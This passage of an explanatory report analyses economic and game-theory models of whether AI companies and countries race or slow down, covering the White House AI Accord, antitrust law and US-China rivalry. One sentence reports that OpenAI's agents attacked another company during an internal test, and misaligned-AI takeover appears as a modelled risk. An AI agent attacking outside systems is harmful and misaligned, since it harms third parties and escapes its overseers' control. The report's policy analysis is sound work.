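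It is hard to tell which plan real companies are following. OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during its September 2026 pause, but a firm that is behind races under both plans. Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI, must have built its new model before the pause.

### A threat that firms would carry out

Firms can sustain pacing with what game theorists call a grim trigger. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever after any departure. If the hazard is 0.9 and each firm sees its rival's speed immediately, a firm that starts racing gets 0.345 instead of 0.400. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that will race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for hazards up to the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both prefer it to a permanent race.

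An unconditional promise to pace would be less effective, because at a hazard of 0.9 the rival could race anyway and get a payoff of 0.417. In the budget model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, such a promise can lead rivals to slow down too, as UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains. The results probably differ because firms in the budget model want speed only to win a single prize, and need less of it against a slower rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, every step forward raises a firm's profit, however far behind its rival is.

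Anthropic's February 2026 policy is also conditional, but has the opposite default. A firm using the grim trigger begins by pacing and stops pacing when it sees a rival racing. Anthropic promised to match its rivals' safety once it had strong evidence that all of them were being careful. If two firms each wait for such evidence, they might never start pacing.

Under the grim trigger, one false report that a rival has sped up would also start a permanent race. The pacing plan allows firms to recover from a small breach, but if the frontier is too far above the threshold, they lose more than they gain by waiting for safety research, and both race forever. At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms give up waiting once they are more than 0.062 above the threshold, a distance they would cover in about an eighth of a unit of time by racing. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is still only 0.093. If today's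 AI systems are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the model gives little reason to expect companies to slow down on their own.

Pacing isn't always the most profitable way to cooperate, either. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than *α* (which isn't true in this example), firms between the two cutoffs can both earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold. Their cooperation then puts everyone else in some danger.

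### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies see each other's released models, but usually not their unreleased ones. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag *L* between building a model and releasing it, and assume that only released models bring profit or danger. If a firm starts racing in secret, its rival notices after *L* units of time. By then the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps permanently if both race afterwards.

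At a hazard of 0.9, their formula for the secret racer's payoff reduces to

0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4*L*)

With no lag, the payoff from racing secretly is 0.345, below the 0.400 from pacing. It rises with the lag and passes 0.400 at about 0.61 units of time, so the firms can't sustain pacing if the lag is longer. At that point the secret racer has a lead of 0.30, which keeps its profit about 36 percent higher than in a level race.

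| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm gains nothing by racing against a rival that paces, even if the rival never finds out. Openness makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure that firms choose it, because racing together is still an equilibrium at every lag if the firms start level and each expects the other to race.

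The 0.61 is in the model's own unit of time, so it is not a forecast in months. If the unit were a year, it would be about seven months, but the firms would value a dollar of profit a year away at only 5 cents. If firms instead discounted at 10 percent a year, the unit would be 30 years, and profits would grow by only about 3 percent a year in a race. Neither set of rates seems realistic for an AI company. The useful result is that if profits grow, danger builds up and firms discount the future ten times as fast, the longest tolerable lag is a tenth as long.

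Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators who track their internal progress, which Amodei and Altman have offered to do. For this to work, the evaluators would have to tell rivals how quickly a company's unreleased models are improving, as well as whether they are safe. They would also have to report sooner than OpenAI did when it restarted training in October 2026.

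The assumption that unreleased models are harmless is doubtful, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test. If unreleased models are dangerous, a company that races in secret faces the danger before it profits, which should make cheating less attractive. But the public may also be in danger before anyone outside the company knows.

### When faster news makes a race more likely

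In the *Racing to Ruin* model, detecting a rival's stop sooner can do harm. Each firm can stop only once and learns of the other's stop after a random delay, and the danger ends when both have stopped. Each firm also fears that its rival may be the kind that never stops.

With the values in the paper's figures, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.74. Suppose each firm thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, and both plan to stop today. A firm that sticks to the plan expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.74, or about 1.67. It could instead keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If news of a stop takes 2 units of time on average, waiting is worth 1.60, so both firms stop. If it takes only 1.25 units, waiting is worth 1.70, so each firm waits for the other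 and both race forever.

If news takes less than about 0.83 units, a firm becomes willing to stop first, because a cooperative rival will follow soon enough. As news gets faster, it therefore undermines the plan to stop together before it makes stopping first worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that faster detection is most useful when firms already have some confidence in each other.

This matters most for restraint that a company can't easily reverse, such as breaking up a research team. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is the better guide to short pauses like OpenAI's 11-day one, which was easy to reverse, because firms in its model can start again at any time.

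### Firms that disagree about the danger

Both firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know the hazard, and each knows that the other knows it. Real experts disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites estimates of that risk from 1,321 AI researchers. The median was 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

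One confident firm is enough to start a race that the other considers a mistake. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.9. The confident firm expects more from racing than from pacing, so the threat of a race will not deter it. The worried firm knows this and, if they are level, races as well, because it expects 0.345 from racing and 0.256 from pacing alone.

A more worried firm might slow down anyway if it is ahead. A leader that believes the hazard is 1.2 would slow down until its confident rival caught up, and then race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly finds that a leading country that fears catastrophe may pause while its rival races. The more worried competitor may then give up its lead to a less worried one.

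Evidence about the danger can help here where promises can't. If the confident firm raised its estimate of the hazard from 0.3 to 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace and could keep each other pacing by threatening to race. But the firm would have to be able to check the evidence itself, because a rival that privately believes the hazard is 0.3 gets 0.556 if it races while the other paces, and so has a reason to exaggerate its fears in public.

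### Paying for speed and for safety

The model leaves out the cost of racing, which makes racing look more attractive than it is. At a hazard of 0.3, if racing took 8 percent of a firm's profit and pacing cost nothing, joint racing would be worth no more than joint pacing. AI companies spend far more than that on research. But a company that has already committed to paying for its chips owes the money whether it races or paces, so that expense is no reason to slow down.

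Safety research is also free in the model, and the firms can't change its pace. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a lab that raises safety research from 5 to 20 percent of its computing power learns 1.5 times as fast. If *g* rose by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Firms facing a hazard of 0.3 could then sustain pacing, and at a hazard of 0.9, racing would no longer be an equilibrium plan. But each firm would pay for its own research while both benefited from the higher threshold, so each might leave the work to the other. Public funding could avoid this problem.

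Slowing down could also slow safety research if researchers need the most capable models for their work. In the extreme case, safety research makes no progress during a pause, so firms that stop above the threshold remain in danger however long they wait.

Pacing also requires a threshold that both firms can see, and nobody can yet read one directly from data. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for pacing a lab by what someone would have to observe to enforce them. To enforce a ceiling on the monthly hazard, for example, outside assessors would have to estimate the hazard itself. Two firms with different assessors could each believe that it was pacing and the other was racing.

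### Unequal rivals and more than two firms

The pacing plan can require a leader to wait while its rival catches up, which a real company may refuse to do. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that might suit unequal rivals better. The weaker side stays out of one line of technology, and the stronger side shares discoveries of a different kind in return. Their model shows that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by breaking it. An AI company would need to offer discoveries that were valuable to its rival but didn't help the rival build the dangerous technology.

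Adding firms makes restraint harder to sustain. In Gan's model, more labs make each lab race harder, as long as the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If five firms follow a grim trigger strategy, each has to watch four others, and any one of them can set off the race. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to pace, the chance that all four are willing is only 66 percent.

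## The White House Accord and a binding limit on speed

A government can slow every company at once, so that none has to trust its rivals to slow down too. The American government had a good opportunity to do this in September 2026, when several heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace. It chose a milder measure. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to checking their AI systems for danger but lets each develop them as fast as it likes.

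### Four layers of checks

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the Accord. Each company agreed to do four things:

1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards, and make sure they don't hack into other systems
2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any faults
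3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee repairs.

The companies will also meet to set safety standards. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

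The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. It also sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit findings.

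The Accord had no deadlines until officials met the signatories on 3 December. By the end of that month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

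These dates weaken the argument in AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* that the Accord required nothing new of its signatories because they all already had all four layers. If they had, they probably wouldn't have needed until the end of December to form a team and hire an auditor. But none of the dates concerns the speed of development.

### The price of one more month

The economist Li Gan compares the Accord with a common rule in the model that introduced the "hazard externality". In the model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A disaster at any lab ruins all three.

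A lab that does less of this research arrives later. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the reduction in danger from one more month of delay, after allowing for the extra exposure. It measures the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the whole period. If *V* is 1 percent, one more month of delay lowers that sum by 0.01.

Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, they accept another month of delay if

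*V* ≥ *r*

A racing lab accepts one only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value assumed or fitted |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Discount rate, the proportion by which a month's wait reduces the value of future profits | 0.25% a month |
| *N* | Number of labs | 3 |
| *κ* | How much an early arrival helps: each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^*κ* | 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5 |
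| *π* | The winner's prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain | 0.5 |

The common rule's hurdle is therefore 0.25 percent. The racing lab's hurdle is 33 times as high, at 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

To see where the difference comes from, suppose each lab has a business worth 100 that it keeps whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize worth 300. Three evenly matched labs each expect 100 + 100 = 200. A lab that delays alone for a month loses 0.25 percent of this to discounting. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected value by 5, or another 2.5 percent. In return, it removes danger only from its own research, which is a third of the total. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75 percent, or *V* is at least 8.25 percent. If all three labs wait together,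 the danger falls at every lab and nobody's chance of winning changes, so each lab loses only the 0.25 percent from discounting.

### What one lab can do alone

| Policy | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 69 months for that lab, 20 for its rivals | 57% |
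| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The lab that slows alone achieves 27 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk. In this case, its rivals slow down as well rather than take advantage of its restraint. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have been about 61 percent. The main problem is that two thirds of the danger comes from labs it doesn't control.

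This is more encouraging than Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that slows down while its rival races makes nobody safer. But Gan finds that a small slowdown by one of three labs makes the others speed up if the prize is less than three times the value of each lab's own business.

By Gan's formulas, a lab that slows alone also lowers its own expected payoff. With a business worth 100 and a prize of 300, each lab expects about 48 from the race, after allowing for disaster and discounting. A lab that slows alone expects about 38, because its chance of winning drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent, while each rival's payoff rises to about 100. Under the common rule, each lab expects about 160. But a lab that went back to 35 percent research while the other two kept to the rule would expect about 230, so a voluntary promise to follow it would not hold.

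The rule is close to a ban. A lab can finish with 0.06 percent of its computing power only because Gan assumes that the total doubles every six months whatever the labs do, making it nearly 3,000 times larger after 69 months. Investors might not pay for that much growth at companies whose models were barely improving.

### What audits could add

The Accord doesn't change a lab's reward for arriving first, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It could still reduce the danger if audits led labs to do more safety research. Gan finds that if every lab had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, racing labs would spend the other 75 percent on capability research, and the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety effort, a binding limit on speed would cut the risk to about 4 percent.

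A fall of 21 points is still larger than the fall a single lab achieves by nearly stopping. But the Accord doesn't require labs to spend five times as much on safety. The labs in this example also have no computing power left for their customers, at no loss to themselves, because the model leaves out customer revenue. A real company that depends on that revenue couldn't do this, so the model probably exaggerates how much of the benefit labs would give back.

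### Assumed inputs and where the model fails

The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses the value of *κ* that produces this result. The model therefore shows how much arriving early would have to matter for labs to race that hard, not whether they do.

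If *κ* were half as large, the labs would spend 8 percent on research, take 29 months and run a 49 percent risk. If it were twice as large, they would spend 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk. Nobody has measured *κ*. The short leads in the chatbot market and Anthropic's rise from behind are consistent with a low value, although a lead may matter more once AI can do AI research.

Gan also recalibrates the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. This was the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI would take over before 2100. The racing lab's hurdle is then 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's, and the rule cuts the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent. With this lower risk, a year's lead needs to multiply a lab's odds by only about 1.12 to explain the same haste.

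If the risk of a takeoff at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no value of *κ* produces the assumed race. The labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even if speed won them nothing, because the danger would be too small to outweigh what they would lose by waiting. The 5 percent median in the survey of AI researchers falls in this range, though Gan argues that the risk should be higher than such general estimates.

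The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so hurrying through a dangerous stage avoids more exposure. Even though the calibration fails, labs facing a 12-month takeoff still race at the 95 percent limit if *κ* stays at 0.075.

Most importantly, if safety research taught the labs nothing, even a common rule would not slow them down.

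### Why publishing everything would slow the labs

In Gan's model, labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, even though one would expect sharing discoveries to speed them up.

All the labs then work from one shared frontier. A lab that does more research advances its rivals as much as itself, so it gains no advantage in the race for the prize. This alone would reduce research from 50 percent of computing power to 0.33 percent. Sharing also changes how a lab weighs danger. With a private frontier, a lab's research has its full effect on the lab's own arrival date but adds to only a third of the industry's hazard. With a shared frontier, the research brings everyone's arrival date forward by a third as much, so the lab's share of the benefit matches its share of the danger. The lab then weighs the two as the industry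 would, and research falls to 0.06 percent.

Gan averages the labs' research rather than adding it up, which leaves out the time they would save by not repeating one another's work. But if sharing made research more productive, the labs would still want the same arrival date and could reach it with less research.

Real releases differ from this ideal. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to hurry again. The four-month lag of the best open-weight models suggests that much remains private. Publishing a finished model also doesn't reveal everything its developer learned in making it. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, as well as criminals who might misuse them. Gan's model leaves out both groups, because its only danger comes from AI that developers fail to control. No lab would want to go first,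 because a lab that publishes alone gives away its lead and gets nothing back.

### People who can't wait

The common rule delays the end of the takeoff by 51 months, along with any cures or wealth the resulting AI would bring, so it may not suit everyone else even if it suits the labs.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. Comfortable people gain less from each increase in consumption, so growth alone may justify only a small risk. Longer lives are a stronger reason to hurry, because the years of life gained directly offset the years that might be lost to extinction. Bostrom's argument for an early launch depends on this gain in lifespan.

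Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day allows a rough comparison with Gan's hurdles. About 0.06 percent of the world's population would die during a month's delay, and AI could have saved at most that many. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, an average person who cared only about surviving should accept a month's delay for any cut in cumulative hazard above 0.06 percent. That hurdle is lower than the 0.25 percent in the labs' common rule, so such a person would want an even slower rule.

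Old and sick people have more to lose by waiting. Someone with a 6 percent chance of dying within the year would have a hurdle of about 0.5 percent a month. A person's hurdle would match the racing lab's 8.3 percent a month if their chance of dying within the year were about 63 percent, or about 19 percent with the 25 percent calibration. Bostrom's argument can therefore support a faster rule than the labs would choose, but on these assumptions it gives few people a reason to want the race.

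The comparison counts only survival. It ignores pain that AI might relieve sooner. A catastrophe that killed fewer people would also justify less delay. A rule with at most a year's delay is easier to defend, since it removes 28 of the 69 percentage points that the full rule removes. Customers would also keep today's AI and could have most of the computing power that capability research used to take.

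### Protecting the companies in front

Large companies can afford auditors and compliance teams more easily than small ones. *Incumbent Advantage* argues that if Congress turned the Accord into law, the six signatories would have written the rules and shown that they complied before anyone else had to. Developers of open-weight models and smaller competitors would have to set up auditing and compliance from scratch.

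A law could reduce this burden by covering only companies that train the most capable models. The burden would then fall mostly on companies that can bear it, though a newcomer would come under the law just as it began to threaten those companies. A speed limit that slowed every lab equally would also keep the followers behind, but they would be free to race if it applied only to the leaders.

Gan's calibration, like the budget model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, gives a reason to welcome fewer competitors. Two racing labs spend 11 percent on research and run a 53 percent risk, while three run a 75 percent risk. But the calibration leaves out what customers lose when competition weakens.

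### A slowdown as an illegal agreement

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as such a restriction, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. If a court saw no purpose in the agreement except to limit production, the agreement would be illegal regardless of its effects. Otherwise, the court would apply the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. A law on joint research gives only partial protection.

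AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson called the request "moat-digging"; he chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety.

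Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any lab with a concern to discuss it. He also pointed to a 2014 policy that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this policy is a poor guide to agreements on release dates or the pace of development, which are much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

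Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many preferred official guidance. One thought a 1978 Supreme Court ruling might seriously hinder any defence based on safety by preventing courts from weighing the benefits of safety against harm to competition. In that case, the Court ruled against an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price, supposedly because cheap engineering was dangerous.

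Official guidance also wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, and the public replies to Amodei's essay contained no joint limit on speed. But the suit shows that even talking about a slowdown may carry legal risk.

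The antitrust objection is strong against a private deal between companies but weak against a law. If Congress sets a limit and each company obeys it, the companies follow a common rule without having conspired. One of the Chamber's experts, who opposed an exemption, favoured regulating AI in advance on the grounds that the major developers lack the incentive to keep it safe on their own.

### Policing half a percent of the computers

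A stock exchange could end the trading race with batch auctions because it controls when everyone trades. But a government enforcing Gan's rule would have to know what each lab was doing with its chips. A lab can use the same chips to serve customers, improve capabilities or test for safety, and it would have a reason to label its capability research as something else.

A lab could greatly improve its chance of winning by cheating only a little. By Gan's formula, a lab that raised its research share from 0.06 to 0.6 percent would finish about 19 months early. If the other two labs obeyed the rule, its chance of winning would rise from 33 to about 68 percent. Auditors would have to detect the misuse of half a percent of its computing power, and do so soon, because the lab's lead would grow until they did.

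The milder rule, with at most a year's delay, would be much easier to police. Each lab would spend 7.7 percent of its computing power on research, and secretly adding the same half a percent would save only about two weeks. The risk would be 6 percent under the full rule and 47 percent under the milder one, but the 6 percent figure assumes that every lab fully obeys a limit it could break with a small fraction of its machines. A government unsure of its inspectors might do better to start with the milder limit and tighten it as the inspectors learn what to look for.

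The Accord could help train those inspectors. Its outside auditors will examine how companies control their models, and a later law could require the auditors to measure research spending too. To do that, they would need access to records of how each company uses its chips, which the Accord doesn't guarantee.

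## Whether rivalry between the United States and China rules out restraint

If Congress limited the speed of AI development, the limit would bind American labs but not Chinese ones. Many American politicians conclude that the United States has to race. They would be right if a small lead brought lasting power and China would race regardless, but both assumptions are doubtful. Even two purely self-interested countries could prefer a joint pause if they feared a catastrophe enough. A slowdown by the United States alone is harder to defend, because its lead is probably a matter of months.

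### The case for racing

Whoever first controls artificial general intelligence might gain enough economic and military superiority to dominate every other country. If that were China, an authoritarian government could entrench its power permanently. China has the same reason to want to be first, so nobody can trust it to stop. If the United States held back its own labs, it would give up its lead without removing the danger, because China would build the same system anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view but add two arguments in its favour: a slowdown may also delay safety research, and self-improving AI could quickly turn a small lead into a large one.

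Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in a 2024 series of essays that reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Amodei and Altman have said that democracies need to build it before authoritarian states do.

The Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made global dominance the goal. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements from officials. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what people intend. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, has also warned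 against falling behind. When AI executives called for pacing in September 2026, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's news feature *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Would China race anyway?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing and change it in two steps. They ask readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously.

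| | Racing alone | Neither races | Both race | Restraint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a joint race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead would be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers in the second row include nuclear war, misuse and the loss of control over AI. In the third row, a country no longer gains by racing against a restrained rival, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing against a restrained rival doesn't leave the country worse off, and it still does better to race if its rival does. A country that couldn't influence its rival could therefore still rationally race with these payoffs.

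The case for restraint depends on the claim that the United States can influence whether China holds back. Suppose the United States gets a payoff of 3 if China holds back, whether or not the United States races. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. If China would hold back with a probability of 70 percent when the United States did, but only 30 percent when the United States raced, restraint would be worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and racing 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. If the probability were 50 percent either way, restraint would be worth 1.5 and racing 2.

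If the United States raced, Chinese leaders could plausibly conclude that they had to race as well. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself for protection and the other sees a threat and does the same. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

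Supporters of racing can cite the Chinese company Alibaba, which announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but one company's plans don't show what the Chinese government would do if the United States slowed down. The choice between racing and restraint depends on the 70 and 30 percent in the example, and nobody has data for either figure.

### How much a lead is worth

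Arbel and Tokson argue that the comparison with the space race fails because AI has no finish line. The first country to land people on the Moon won the space race, but a country with the best AI has to keep improving it. They think a country could win for good only by disabling its rival, through conquest or the threat of annihilation.

They also argue that knowledge leaks from leaders to followers. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. But the release showed that the approach worked, and China's DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Followers can also train a model on a better model's answers, which developers call distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

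Four months is also a fair guess at the gap today. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, which is a rough guide to China's position because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. But the estimate covers only public models. Companies in either country may have better ones they haven't released, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

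The American lead in chips looks more durable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending American policy. But Arbel and Tokson also accept that leads based on factories and manufacturing skill can last for decades, as they have in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines.

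Self-improving AI is the best reason to think that a lead of a few months could matter. If AI made research ten times as fast, a country that reached this stage four months before its rival would, in those four months, make progress that would take 40 months at today's pace. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish, and that the rival would also speed up once it reached the same stage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage may require being many generations of AI ahead, and that a rival could steal the leader's models. They rate the security of AI companies at level 2 or 3 out of 5, where only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

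A lead that looked decisive might be dangerous to hold. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country about to lose its independence might prefer to attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They think leaders are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least until they see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. But the belief that the winner will dominate the loser, which makes a country want to race, also gives the loser its strongest reason to fight.

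### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sets out when two selfish countries would both pause. Each either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk but makes it slower. The result depends on four other quantities:

- the **capability gap**, or how far ahead one country is
- the **winner's advantage**, which is 1 if losing safely is worth nothing and 0 if it is as good as winning
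- the **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, measured against the value of a safe victory
- **technological uncertainty**, which determines how often the weaker country wins.

Suppose the countries are level, a safe victory is worth 100, the winner's advantage is 1 and uncertainty is 0.1, one of the settings in the paper. A country that races alone then wins 82 percent of the time. The formulas give these average payoffs:

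| Loss from a catastrophe | Both pause | Both race | Racing alone | Pausing alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 27.5 | 57.2 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 400 | 50 | −17.5 | 20.4 | −30.8 | Assurance game |
| 1,000 | 50 | −107.5 | −53.1 | −104.4 | Pausing is always better |

Each country will pause if the other does once the loss passes 159, and whatever the other does once it passes 886.

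A smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the limits would fall to 81 and 591. Doubling the uncertainty, with the winner's advantage back at 1, lowers them to 76 and 216, because a country that races alone then wins only 68 percent of the time. This uncertainty measures luck, though the paper describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, one country always wins unless there is a catastrophe.

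A large lead can also make restraint more likely. If one country would win 90 percent of the time at equal speed, it pauses even against a racing rival once the loss passes 97, because it would still win 67 percent of the time if it paused. The weaker country keeps racing until the loss passes 366, after which both pause.

These figures probably make a moratorium look too attractive, because a "pause" in the model still ends with one country safely building superintelligence. A real moratorium would at least postpone the benefits. If the delay cut the value of a joint pause from 50 to 25, two evenly matched countries would stick to it only if they feared a loss of at least 363, instead of 159.

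### If the risk isn't 15 percent

The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper puts the median estimate for extinction at around 5 percent, but cites an earlier survey that found a 31 percent risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. The surveys covered the risk from AI in general, whereas the model's input is the extra risk from racing.

The number that sets the risk also sets how much speed a country gains by racing, so raising it makes racing both faster and more dangerous. The last two columns show what happens if the gain in speed stays the same.

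| Risk from racing | Loss needed to pause if the rival does | Loss needed to pause even if the rival races | First limit, speed gain fixed | Second limit, speed gain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 293 | 516 | 677 | 3,208 |
| 15% | 159 | 886 | 159 | 886 |
| 30% | 58 | 2,127 | 29 | 306 |

A higher risk makes a joint pause easier to sustain in both versions. At a 5 percent risk, the pause can be sustained only if each country considers a catastrophe about three to seven times as bad as a safe victory is good. That isn't an extreme view of human extinction, though a leader who doubts that extinction is possible won't share it. The case for one country pausing alone is much less robust, because a higher risk strengthens it in one version and weakens it in the other.

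Restraint depends more on what leaders believe about the danger of AI than on the danger itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments have become more worried since 2023, and cites President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results. But Trump rescinded that order in one of his first acts in office, so official concern can also decline.

### How much one country could slow down

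With a four-month lead, the United States could delay its own progress by a total of four months before China drew level. If it developed AI at half speed while China continued at full speed, China would catch up after eight months, and the United States would have made four months' progress by then. If the United States slowed only to three quarters of full speed, China would need 16 months to catch up, but the total delay would still be four months.

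The delay could be longer if China relies on American discoveries. Suppose half of China's speed comes from copying, and that half falls in proportion when the United States slows down. The same lead would then allow a delay of eight months. A country that wanted to keep part of its lead would have to accept a shorter delay.

In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety research "an extra year or two". A four-month lead doesn't allow that much time. The United States would need a longer lead or a matching slowdown in China, and pursuing both at once may be difficult. Limits on chip exports could lengthen the lead, but they also give China a reason to see American talk of restraint as an attempt to hold it back. Trump has noted another drawback, that China will make chips itself if the United States won't sell them.

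### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's foreign ministry first dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, so the ministry may have been objecting to that rather than to the idea of limits. Ten days later, on a visit to the White House, Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's request doesn't prove that China would slow down, since the country that is behind gains most from a limit on the one ahead.

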